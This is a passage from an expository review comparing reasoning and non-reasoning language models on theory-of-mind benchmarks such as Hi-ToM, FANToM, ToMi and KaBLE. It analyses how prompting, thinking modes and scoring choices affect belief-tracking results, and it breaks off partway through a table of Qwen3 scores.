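# Reasoning traces and belief tracking: how reasoning and non-reasoning language models perform on social-cognition tasks

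## Belief-tracking tests, forward passes and reasoning traces

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978, in an article on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Developmental psychologists then designed tests of it for children, and in the 2020s researchers began to give similar tests to large language models. Some of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, others answer at once, and some can do either, depending on a setting. Researchers can therefore try to measure how written reasoning affects a model's ability to keep track of who believes and knows what.

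Social cognition covers more than belief. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a taxonomy with seven categories: intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts, beliefs and non-literal communication such as irony and white lies. Much of the testing of language models focuses on beliefs, partly because a program can mark the answers. Once a story establishes who saw what, the right answer to a question about belief usually follows.

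### The false-belief test

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the standard test in 1983, for children aged three to nine. According to the abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, the child watches a protagonist put an object in one place, then sees it moved to another while the protagonist is away. The child has to work out that the protagonist still believes it is in the old place. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task in 1985 so that autistic children could take it, and most people know their version. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to her own box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, but children younger than four or five typically pick the box, where the marble really is.

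This is a false-belief question, meaning one about what a character believes when that belief differs from reality. In the matching true-belief question, one fact changes and Sally watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer becomes the box. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduces BigToM, a benchmark built from such variations. In one of its stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the two versions. A model that always names the original milk gets every false-belief item right without tracking anyone's beliefs, but this kind of rule, called a shortcut, fails on the true-belief items.

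True-belief items prove very little on their own. In *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) adopt a requirement from psychology that the respondent's own view must differ from the character's, which they call "non-merging". If you and I both think the remote control is on the sofa, and you say that I think it is there, nobody can tell whether you consulted my belief or your own. A language model that has read the whole story has all the information in it, so only a character who missed something can hold a different view. True-belief items are useful as a check on the false-belief items paired with them.

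A model may pass belief-tracking tests without reaching its answers the way people do. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish two meanings of "having theory of mind": giving the answers people give, and reaching them by the computation people use. They draw an analogy to the mirror test, which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its own forehead after seeing its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in view. The robot would pass, but we would learn nothing about self-recognition. Benchmark scores measure whether a model gives the answers people give. A written chain of reasoning appears to show the computation behind those answers, but whether it does has to be tested separately.

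### A cake, a tin and a window

Anna and Ben are in the kitchen and see a cake in a tin. Anna leaves. Ben moves the cake to the fridge, not knowing that Anna is watching him through the window. Both then go away, and Cara moves the cake to the cupboard.

The order of a question is the number of nested beliefs it names. A question about reality has order zero.

| Question | Order | Answer | Reason |
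|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the cake? | 0 | cupboard | Cara put it there |
| Where does Ben think it is? | 1 | fridge | He put it there and missed Cara's move |
| Where does Anna think it is? | 1 | fridge | She saw Ben's move and missed Cara's |
| Where does Anna think Ben thinks it is? | 2 | fridge | She saw him put it there |
| Where does Ben think Anna thinks it is? | 2 | tin | As far as Ben knows, she last saw it there |

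Because of the window, Anna's own belief differs from the belief Ben attributes to her. Without it, both beliefs would point to the tin, and a model that ignored the words "Ben think" and reported Anna's belief would get the last question right. With the window, that model wrongly answers "fridge".

The two second-order questions also differ in how much of the story they draw on. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this by splitting a question into layers and finding the latest event that settles each one. The number of distinct events is the question's effective order. For "where does Anna think Ben thinks it is", the layers are what Anna thinks and what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Ben's move, which Anna watched, settles both, so the effective order is one. For "where does Ben think Anna thinks it is", Ben's move settles what Ben thinks, but only the original sight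 of the tin settles what he thinks Anna thinks, so the effective order is two. The effective order can never exceed the number of layers, and in many published questions it is well below it.

Questions about more deeply nested beliefs soon depend on facts the story doesn't give. For example, the answer to "Where does Anna think Ben thinks Anna thinks the cake is?" is the tin if Anna realises that Ben never noticed her, but nothing in the story above establishes whether she does. Test writers have to fill such gaps with explicit assumptions. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), whose questions go up to fourth order, attaches a list of them to every story, including that a character tends to trust someone who left the room later than they did.

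Numbering conventions vary too. He et al. count from zero, as above. Another test, MoToMQA, has published levels up to six, but these count the respondent and every mental-state verb, including verbs that are side by side rather than nested. You et al. find only three or four nested mental states in its level-six statements.

### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Nine of them recur in research on reasoning and belief tracking.

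| Benchmark | Material | Answer format | Highest order | Subject of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Short generated stories of the Sally-Anne kind | Open-ended | 2 | Where an object is, was, or seems to a character to be |
| Hi-ToM | Longer generated stories with five characters, half with deceptive claims | 15 options | 4 | Where an object is, or seems to a character to be |
| FANToM | Conversations that characters leave and rejoin | Options, free text, lists, yes/no | 2 | Who knows what the others said |
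| BigToM | Stories that GPT-4 wrote from a template | 2 options | 1 | Beliefs and actions after a change that a character saw or missed |
| OpenToM | Longer stories, characters with stated personalities | 2 or 3 options | 2 | Facts about the physical world and characters' psychological states |
| ToMBench | Items from many kinds of psychological task | 4 options | 2 | Beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge, non-literal speech |
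| ToMATO | Conversations between role-playing language models | 4 options | 2 | What a speaker believes, wants, feels, intends or knows |
| MMToM-QA | Video and text about a person at home | 2 options | 1 | The person's beliefs and goals |
| ExploreToM | Stories that a search program makes difficult | Open-ended, yes/no | 2 | Beliefs about locations and other facts, and memory |

Scores on these tests can't be compared directly, because random guessing earns 50% on BigToM and about 7% on Hi-ToM. The orders in the table are also less certain than they look. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, class ToMBench as first-order, whereas You and colleagues list it with a maximum order of two.

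The tests differ as much in material as in format. ToMi and Hi-ToM stories are modelled directly on the Sally-Anne test, with objects, containers and people who leave rooms, but Hi-ToM stories average 26 lines and ToMi stories nine. Kim and colleagues used conversations for FANToM because narration tends to reveal the answer with sentences such as "Carlos did not see this". In one of their dialogues, Kailey goes for a coffee while Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. A model asked what breed Kailey thinks the dog is should answer that she doesn't know, rather than attribute a false belief to her. Other questions test the same fact by asking the model to list everyone who knows the breed, or to say yes or no for each person. Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" if it gets one format right and another wrong.

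*OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness of the older stories, whose characters have no personality and no reason to act. Characters in *OpenToM* have stated traits and move objects because they want to. Models at the time did well on some questions about the physical world but fell short on questions about characters' psychological states. A gain from written reasoning on questions about where an object is may therefore not carry over to questions about how a character feels.

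### One token per forward pass

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The vector for "bat" might at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, then only the equipment if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

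A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers, and it yields one next token. To write a sentence, the model repeats this process. Gong and colleagues describe the loop in pseudo-code. Each pass computes the next token's probabilities *p* = *f*(*x* ⊕ *Y*), where *x* is the prompt, *Y* is the text written so far, and ⊕ joins two pieces of text. The program picks a token according to *p*, adds it to the end of *Y*, and runs the model again. It stops at an end marker or a length limit.

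Each token a model writes becomes input to every later pass, and it is the only new information carried from one pass to the next. Working systems store intermediate vectors to save time, but a fresh run over the same text would produce the same vectors. The fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can compute in a single pass. Writing text lets it compute more steps across passes, up to the maximum text length.

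A reasoning trace is text that a model writes before its answer (researchers also call it a chain of thought or a scratchpad). Answering without one is direct answering. Suppose a model has read the cake story and must choose the letter of the option that says where Ben thinks Anna thinks the cake is. If it answers directly, the layers of a single forward pass must together take into account that Anna left, that Ben doesn't know she looked through the window, and that Cara is irrelevant. If it first writes "Anna left when the cake was in the tin. Ben does not know that she looked through the window," the pass that produces the letter has those two sentences in its input, and most of the inference is already done.

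An answer can be long without containing a reasoning trace. A model that replies "Ben thinks that Anna thinks the cake is in the tin" runs a dozen or so forward passes before it produces "tin", but the earlier words repeat the question and record no intermediate result.

### From prompted steps to reasoning models

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, trace how the practice developed. In 2022 researchers found that a few worked examples in the prompt, each with its steps written out, led large models to write steps of their own and improved their results in mathematics and logic. Other researchers soon got a similar effect with no examples at all, by adding "let's think step by step".

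Developers then began training models to write traces, rather than only prompting for them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3, is one trained in this or a similar way to write a long trace before answering. The problems come largely from mathematics and programming, so it is an open question how far writing long traces helps with belief-tracking questions like the one about Anna and Ben.

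Some models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the reasoning trace on or off without changing the weights, the numbers learned in training. Alibaba's Qwen3 models work this way, and so did the version of Claude that de Haan and colleagues tested. Others have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how long they reason.

Outside researchers cannot always read a model's reasoning trace. Gong and colleagues left o3 out of their analysis of trace lengths because OpenAI does not disclose the model's reasoning. De Haan and colleagues received summaries of the reasoning from both GPT-5 and Claude. GPT-5's summaries often omitted most of the reasoning, so the researchers asked it to explain its answers afterwards. Such an explanation is a different kind of evidence from a trace because it cannot have helped produce the answer.

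### What the comparisons compare

A "non-reasoning model" often uses more than one forward pass to settle its answer, because chat models readily write out steps in their visible answers and some benchmark prompts tell them to. Hi-ToM, for example, pairs every question with two prompts, one asking for only the answer and the other also asking for a step-by-step explanation. The released data contain both copies of each question.

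A prominent comparison by Gong and colleagues seems to have mixed prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning with prompts that didn't. In that comparison, the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 scores 0.694 on Hi-ToM. In a later experiment on prompting, they report 0.665 for the same model without step-by-step prompts and 0.723 with them, which average to exactly 0.694. Qwen3-32B with thinking off fits the same pattern, with scores of 0.525 and 0.647 that average to its main score of 0.586. They also count 233 order-zero questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in both modes, but Hi-ToM has only 120 distinct questions at that order, so the test must have included both the step-by-step copy of each question and the copy without that request. About half of the "non-reasoning" answers in the main comparison therefore came from prompts that asked for written steps.

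Studies of how reasoning affects belief tracking make three different comparisons, and Gong and colleagues make all of them in one paper. One is between different models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, or o3 and GPT-4o. This comparison is useful for choosing a model, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of the trace, because the models also differ in their training, and sometimes in size and age.

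Another comparison tests one model, such as Qwen3-32B, with thinking switched on and off. The weights are identical, so a gap in scores must come from what the model writes or from how the setting changes its behaviour. With thinking off, the model keeps any changes that reasoning training made to its weights, so it is not equivalent to a model that was never trained to reason. It may also still work through the story in its visible answer unless the prompt or a length limit prevents it.

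The remaining comparison is between answering directly and writing a prompted trace first. It comes closest to isolating the effect of writing a trace, provided that the direct condition allows only the answer. But prompted traces are usually much shorter than those a reasoning model is trained to produce, so a small effect here does not show that long, trained traces would also have a small effect.

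Results from one comparison cannot be assumed to hold for another, even within a single study. You et al. ran the same four models with direct answers, with prompts to reason step by step, and with thinking turned on. Their main direct-answer scores cover stories told as both prose and dialogue, while their step-by-step scores cover only prose. Part of any difference between these scores could therefore come from the story format.

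## How reasoning and non-reasoning models compare on belief-tracking benchmarks

Several research groups have given the same belief questions to reasoning models and to standard chat models. The reasoning models do better on some tests, about the same on others, and occasionally worse. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) found all three outcomes in one set of experiments, in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. Their main aim was to test thought-tracing, a procedure in which a model writes down and weighs guesses about a character's mental state. For comparison, they ran five reasoning models and four standard models on four benchmarks, testing the standard models with and without a prompt to reason step by step.

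### A shift towards assuming false beliefs

One of the four benchmarks was a reworded version of ToMi with less formulaic sentences. The table gives selected scores, in per cent. The FANToM score is the percentage of conversations in which a model answered every question correctly.

| Model | ToMi, false belief | ToMi, true belief | ToMi, average | FANToM, all right | BigToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
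| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 | 11.1 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 76.0 | 58.0 | 67.0 | 40.7 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.5 | 66.0 | 54.8 | 1.9 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, step-by-step prompt | 70.5 | 46.0 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 74.3 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 | 44.4 | 98.3 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 | 37.9 | 98.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
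| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 1.9 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 | 37.9 | 96.8 |
| QwQ-32B-preview | 27.5 | 90.0 | 58.8 | 0.0 | 93.6 |

Judged only on false-belief questions, o1-preview seems to have solved the test that GPT-4o mostly failed, but it got nearly two thirds of the true-belief questions wrong. In the Sally-Anne story, o1-preview always answers that Sally will look in the basket when she didn't see the object being moved, and it usually gives the same answer when she did.

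A model that always named the object's earlier location would score 100% on false-belief questions and 0% on true-belief ones, and a model that always named the present location would score the reverse. Both would average 50%, so only the part of an average above 50% suggests that a model can tell the two kinds of story apart. GPT-4o averaged 59.5% and o1-preview 68%. If every wrong answer named the object's other location, GPT-4o chose the earlier location in 29% of its answers and o1-preview in 82%. So o1-preview distinguished the stories better than GPT-4o, but by much less than their false-belief scores of 100% and 38.5% suggest.

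Moving o3-mini from low to high reasoning effort raised its false-belief score by 37 points and lowered its true-belief score by the same amount, so its average stayed at 64%. Kim and colleagues report that true-belief scores get worse as effort increases, but de Haan and colleagues point out that o1's rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort.

Kim and colleagues suggest investigating how reinforcement learning influences this trade-off. Their results show that prompting alone can produce much of it. When they asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its false-belief score doubled, its true-belief score fell by more than 20 points, and its average came within a point of o1-preview's. Gemini 1.5 Pro shifted in the same direction. QwQ-32B-preview, although a reasoning model, still leaned towards answering with the object's present location.

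### Getting every question right

GPT-4o and o1-preview differ most in average performance on FANToM, where o1-preview got every question right in four times as many conversations as GPT-4o. The percentages are consistent with a total of 54 conversations, in which case o1-preview would have got every question right in 24 and GPT-4o in six.

A score that requires every answer in a set to be correct magnifies differences between models. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, independently of the others, it will get all ten right about 11% of the time. At 92% per question, that rises to about 43%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a new skill, although these figures are only illustrative because errors within a real conversation are not independent.

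A step-by-step prompt again closed most of the gap, raising GPT-4o's score to 40.7% (22 of 54 conversations). Two of the reasoning models, o3-mini and QwQ-32B-preview, scored close to zero. Answer format also affected scores on this benchmark. Kim and colleagues gave the reasoning models extra formatting instructions because they scored significantly lower without them.

The step-by-step rows explain why two groups of researchers drew different conclusions from the same data. Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do not consistently outperform standard models prompted to reason. De Haan and colleagues reprint the scores without the step-by-step rows and conclude that reasoning models do significantly better than most others on most of the benchmarks. Their comparison is mainly between models that write a trace and models not asked to write one, so it gives little reason to think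 that training a model to reason adds much beyond what a prompt can achieve.

Nearly every model scores close to the maximum on BigToM, so the benchmark cannot show whether reasoning improves belief tracking. Kim and colleagues found errors in some of its stories and answers, so they asked 510 people to re-annotate 600 scenarios and kept the 249 on which agreement exceeded 90%. On this subset, GPT-4o scored 98% and o1-preview scored 98.3%. The only large change came from asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to reason step by step, which lowered its score from 98% to 74.3%.

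Models that do better on belief questions do not necessarily do much better than chance on goal questions, as results on MMToM-QA show. The benchmark's questions are about a person searching a home for an object, and Kim and colleagues used 200 from the text-only part. On the belief questions, GPT-4o scored 74.5% and o1-preview 96%. On the questions about what the person was looking for, they scored 39.8% and 51%, while guessing between the two options would score about 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 24.5% on the goal questions, so its errors must have been systematic. The researchers found one likely cause in the mistakes made with thought-tracing. The models tended to infer that the person wanted an object they kept seeing, even though someone who repeatedly sees an object and keeps searching is probably looking for something else.

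The length of a model's reasoning was also a poor predictor of whether its answer was right. On the reworded ToMi, the reasoning models wrote far more for belief questions than for factual ones, and they wrote more on the belief questions they got wrong than on those they got right. On MMToM-QA, the reasoning before wrong answers was no longer than the reasoning before right ones.

Scores on FANToM have risen since the benchmark appeared. In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, got every question right in 12.3% of the question sets. In an independent re-run in 2026, GPT-5.5 did so in 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%. Graduate students scored 87.5% in the original study.

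The re-run covered 174 of the 870 question sets, sampled to preserve the original mix of question types and conversation lengths. With a sample of that size, chance could move a score like GPT-5.5's by about seven points either way. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, graded the answers, whereas the original study used text-matching rules and a text-similarity measure.

The newer models did well when a question offered two possible beliefs to choose from, but worse when they had to list everyone who knew a fact. They sometimes credited a latecomer with information from before that person arrived. At other times they left people off the list because those people had never explicitly said they had taken the information in.

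At least one answer marked wrong is debatable. Elena hears Collin describe a family tradition and leaves. Nina then enters and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know the tradition, since she wasn't there when he described it. The model answered that he believes she does know it, which makes sense if he has mistaken her for Elena. The human score may therefore not be the right target for a model that reads the conversations carefully.

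The rise from 12.3% to 67.4% cannot be attributed specifically to reasoning traces, because three years of progress separate GPT-4 from GPT-5.5 and the re-run did not test the newer models without reasoning.

### Robustness and new abilities

De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning makes a model more robust, meaning more likely to find an answer already within its reach, but doesn't give it a new ability. To study this, they gave a set of tests adapted from psychology to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with thinking on and off.

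The tests included several versions of the Sally-Anne story. In Strange Stories, the model has to explain why a character said something that isn't literally true, for example as a joke or a white lie. The Imposing Memory test has true-or-false questions about a longer story. Some of the questions are about nested mental states, and others are only about facts. The tests also included 14 items based on work by Tomer Ullman, who showed in 2023 that small changes to well-known false-belief stories made GPT-3 fail. The researchers wrote new stories in case the models had seen Ullman's during training.

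Each answer earned no mark, half a mark or a full mark. A model could get half a mark if its reasoning came close, or if it gave a wrong answer and corrected itself when asked why. All five systems had perfect scores on the first-order Sally-Anne stories. The other results are below, averaged over question types where there are several.

| Test | Claude, thinking | Claude, no thinking | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini |
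|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne, second order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Strange Stories | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Imposing Memory, mental states | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Altered stories (marks out of 14) | 10 | 7 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 |

The samples are very small. There were only three Sally-Anne stories at each order, so Grok's 0.67 reflects a single wrong answer. On the mental-state questions of the Imposing Memory test, Claude without thinking did as well as DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Claude's scores with and without thinking differ clearly only on the altered stories, by three marks.

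Those three marks are made up of six half marks. On every altered story where thinking helped, Claude had already earned half a mark without it, as one would expect if thinking makes an existing ability more reliable. But the marking also contributes to this pattern. When thinking was off, the researchers asked Claude a follow-up question, which gave it a chance to reconsider, whereas with thinking on they took the summary of its reasoning as the explanation.

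Every system except GPT-5 scored zero on four of the altered stories, and GPT-5 earned only two half marks. In two of these stories the container is transparent, and in the other two the object lies on top of something instead of inside it, so the returning character can immediately see where the object is. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the alterations are less trivial than they look because solving these items requires picturing the scene. A simpler possibility is that the systems wrongly treat the character as mistaken because the stories resemble the standard false-belief test. o1-preview made the same error on ToMi's true-belief questions. Claude was no more robust to these alterations with thinking than without it.

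The argument that reasoning adds no new ability also draws on work outside theory of mind. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning made models more efficient at finding correct answers but did not let them solve problems that the base model, the version before this training, could not. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If reasoning training only adds robustness, a base model should catch up on belief questions as *k* grows, whereas if it adds an ability, the base model should still fail some questions at any *k*.

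De Haan and colleagues propose this experiment for future work, and their conclusion remains a hypothesis until someone runs it. They acknowledge that Claude with thinking off is no substitute for a base model. The experiment would also need open-ended questions, because random guessing on a two-option question produces at least one right answer in five attempts about 97% of the time. A base model would therefore appear to catch up even if it couldn't track beliefs.

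### Setting aside what the model knows

In most of these tests, the model has information that a character lacks. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that creates a similar conflict without a story. Its 13,000 questions cover the difference between belief, knowledge and fact. Unlike a belief, knowledge has to be true. In one of the benchmark's 13 tasks, the user states a belief, such as that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and asks the model whether the user holds it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true.

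On average, models confirmed 92.1% of true beliefs but only 54.4% of the user's false ones. They did better, at 80.7%, when the false belief belonged to a third person such as James or Mary. The 24 models include o1 and DeepSeek-R1, but these averages do not separate reasoning models from the rest.

A later experiment shows how written reasoning can lead a model to the wrong answer on this task. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, asked ten open-weight models KaBLE's question using 18 expressions such as "I suppose" and "I vaguely remember". They had another language model classify a sample of the reasoning traces and checked its labels against their own on 200 traces. In about 43% of the sample, the model's main strategy was to check whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, answers that followed such a check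 were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for all other answers.

Some questions that invite fact-checking might also be harder for other reasons, so the researchers varied the instructions too. With expressions such as "I believe" and "I think", accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with no special instruction, 80.7% when they forbade fact-checking and 37.2% when they required it. The models could evidently confirm that a speaker held a false belief, but they often answered whether the claim was true instead. A longer trace spent checking the claim would not help. The experiment did not compare reasoning models with standard ones, so it does not show which kind makes this mistake more often.

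*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) tests models on the word game Decrypto, in which a player similarly has to disregard what it knows to predict what an opponent will do. Two teammates, an encoder and a decoder, share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, the encoder receives a three-digit code such as 2-3-4 and gives a hint for the keyword matching each digit, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The decoder tries to work out the code, and so does an opposing interceptor, who sees the hints and the codes from earlier turns but never the keywords. The encoder therefore needs hints that the decoder will understand but the interceptor won't.

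Lupu and colleagues report that recent reasoning models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, did significantly worse on some theory-of-mind tasks than an older standard model, Llama 3.1-70B. One of their two tests adapts an experiment in which a child finds pencils in a Smarties box and is then asked what they had expected to find, or what another child would expect before opening it. In the adapted version, the model plays an interceptor and first guesses the hidden keywords. The researchers then reveal the keywords and ask, in separate prompts, what the model had thought they were and what a second interceptor would think they are.

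In the lenient version, any answer other than the true keywords counts as correct. Most models scored highly, and Llama was only slightly ahead. In the strict version, the answer must match the model's original guess, and no model passed more than 10% of the time. Because the prompts are independent, the model cannot see that guess and has to reconstruct it. The researchers reduced random variation by setting the sampling temperature to zero, but not every model allows this. They also scored only the turns on which a model had guessed wrong, so the models were not all scored on the same ones.

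The other experiment, which asked the model, as encoder, to predict the interceptor's guess, produced a clearer difference. Every model except Llama predicted that the interceptor would find the right code on nearly every turn, when the real rate was about 52%. They did so even on the first turn, when the interceptor has no earlier hints and can only pick one of the 24 codes at random. These models seem to have attributed their own knowledge of the keywords to the interceptor, who didn't have it.

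Llama's predictions of the interceptor's guesses were nevertheless less accurate overall. This is weaker evidence for the other models than it seems, because an encoder that always predicts the true code will be right about 52% of the time without considering what the interceptor knows.

Reasoning models did better at playing the game. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games between human teams and an interceptor, then replayed them with different models as the interceptor. DeepSeek-R1 made 15 interceptions on average and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking made 14, compared with ten for GPT-4o and about eight for Llama 3.1-70B. But success as an interceptor does not necessarily require much belief tracking, since a simple program that only compares word similarity made nine interceptions, about as many as GPT-4o. In the decoder role, Claude 3.7 came closest to the human players, while DeepSeek-R1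 had slightly more misunderstandings than GPT-4o.

### Other differences between the models

More recent comparisons have not produced a consistent ranking either. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) adapts stories from BigToM and OpenToM to test whether models can identify when a character has good reason to change their mind. For example, Noor should stop believing that a cappuccino contains oat milk if she tastes almond in the foam, but not if she only sees a carton of almond milk nearby.

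When asked only whether a character's belief should change, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3.1 both scored 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%, GPT-4o 70.2% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 67.4%, the lowest of the five. When asked what the character would now believe, Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 75.4%, the highest of all 18 models, and DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3.1, 70% to 65.1%. Three graduate students averaged about 94% on both tasks. Some of the models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, can run with or without thinking, so they don't fit permanently into either the reasoning or the non-reasoning group.

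Grouping models by whether they reason can also overstate the effect of reasoning. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan actions that give someone else a false belief. The differences it reports imply that GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of roughly 440 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34%. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never succeeded. The Haiku models have no thinking mode and the other four can all reason before they act, so comparing group averages would strongly favour reasoning. But the Haiku models are also older and were built to be small and cheap. The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can both reason, is larger than the gap between Gemini and the Haiku models.

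In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models a false-belief test on which people had scored 98.3%, and the models averaged 77.2%. Only three of the 54 wrote a reasoning trace, and all three were small: a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 14 billion. Despite the panel's size, the results therefore provide little evidence of how large reasoning models perform.

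The reasoning and standard models also differ in their training data. FANToM has been public since 2023, so the training data of newer models may include its conversations or discussions of them. This is more likely for the reasoning models in these comparisons, which are mostly newer than the standard ones.

Accuracy can be almost the same when a single model is tested with thinking on and off. *OmniToM* (2026) reports that, in a check on 21 stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled characters' beliefs with 92.9% accuracy with thinking on and 93.0% with it off.

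DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are unusually well matched for two different models. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model, so they have the same size and the same pretraining data. Gong and colleagues found that R1 generally failed to outperform V3 on theory-of-mind tests. But the two models were trained differently from there, and R1's training may have changed how it processes a story as well as how much it writes. R1's reasoning traces could have raised its score while other effects of its training lowered it, leaving the two models with the same score.

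## The same model with more, less or no reasoning

Varying only how much a model writes before it answers is a cleaner test than comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, because the weights stay the same. The easiest way to do this is to change the prompt.

### Asking for written steps

When He and colleagues released Hi-ToM in 2023, they tested step-by-step prompts on it. According to Gong and colleagues, the prompts did not significantly help the models of the time and may have made them easier to mislead with characters' deceptive claims. Later models gained more from such prompts. On Hi-ToM, DeepSeek-V3's score rose by about six points and Qwen3-32B's, with thinking off, by 12. On FANToM, GPT-4o's score rose by almost 30 points.

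Small models still gain little. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, compared several prompts on three of them. They took the answer option to which each model assigned the highest probability, so their baseline involves no written reasoning. The best prompt for each model raised its Hi-ToM score from 41.4% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 40.7% to 43.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 32.6% to 34.8% for GPT-oss-20B. Plain "step by step" instructions were never the best prompt on Hi-ToM. Adding answered questions from the same group of stories to the prompt helped much more, raising Llama and Qwen to about 60%.

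Their results on another benchmark, SimpleToM, suggest why the content of the text matters. On questions with two options, Llama identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Its accuracy in predicting behaviour rose to 63.2% when the prompt included a reminder of the mental state. The model could already identify the mental state, so the reminder helped by putting it in the text. A reasoning trace can have the same effect if the model writes down the relevant belief, but it may write something else.

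### Thinking switched on and off

Gong and colleagues compared nine models on Hi-ToM, ToMATO and ToMBench. Two Qwen3 models are each counted twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. For each pair, the table shows the proportion of correct answers from the non-reasoning model, then from the reasoning model.

| Pair | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 0.558, 0.481 | 0.705, 0.648 | 0.674, 0.729 |
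| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 0.586, 0.680 | 0.732, 0.714 | 0.754, 0.775 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 0.694, 0.549 | 0.782, 0.749 | 0.763, 0.801 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 0.607, 0.547 | 0.822, 0.792 | 0.797, 0.803 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 0.607, 0.747 | 0.822, 0.817 | 0.797, 0.818 |

Only the two Qwen3 rows compare the same weights with and without thinking. Thinking raised three scores and lowered three. With it, both models scored higher on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO. On Hi-ToM, the smaller model lost eight points and the larger one gained nine.

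Most of Qwen3-8B's gain on ToMBench came from belief questions, where its score rose from 0.656 to 0.833. Its score on knowledge questions fell from 0.555 to 0.479. On ToMATO, thinking barely changed its score on first-order beliefs (0.717 and 0.719) but lowered its score on second-order beliefs from 0.595 to 0.493.

The Hi-ToM scores also depend on the order of the question.

| Order | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
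|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.679 | 0.629 | 0.775 |
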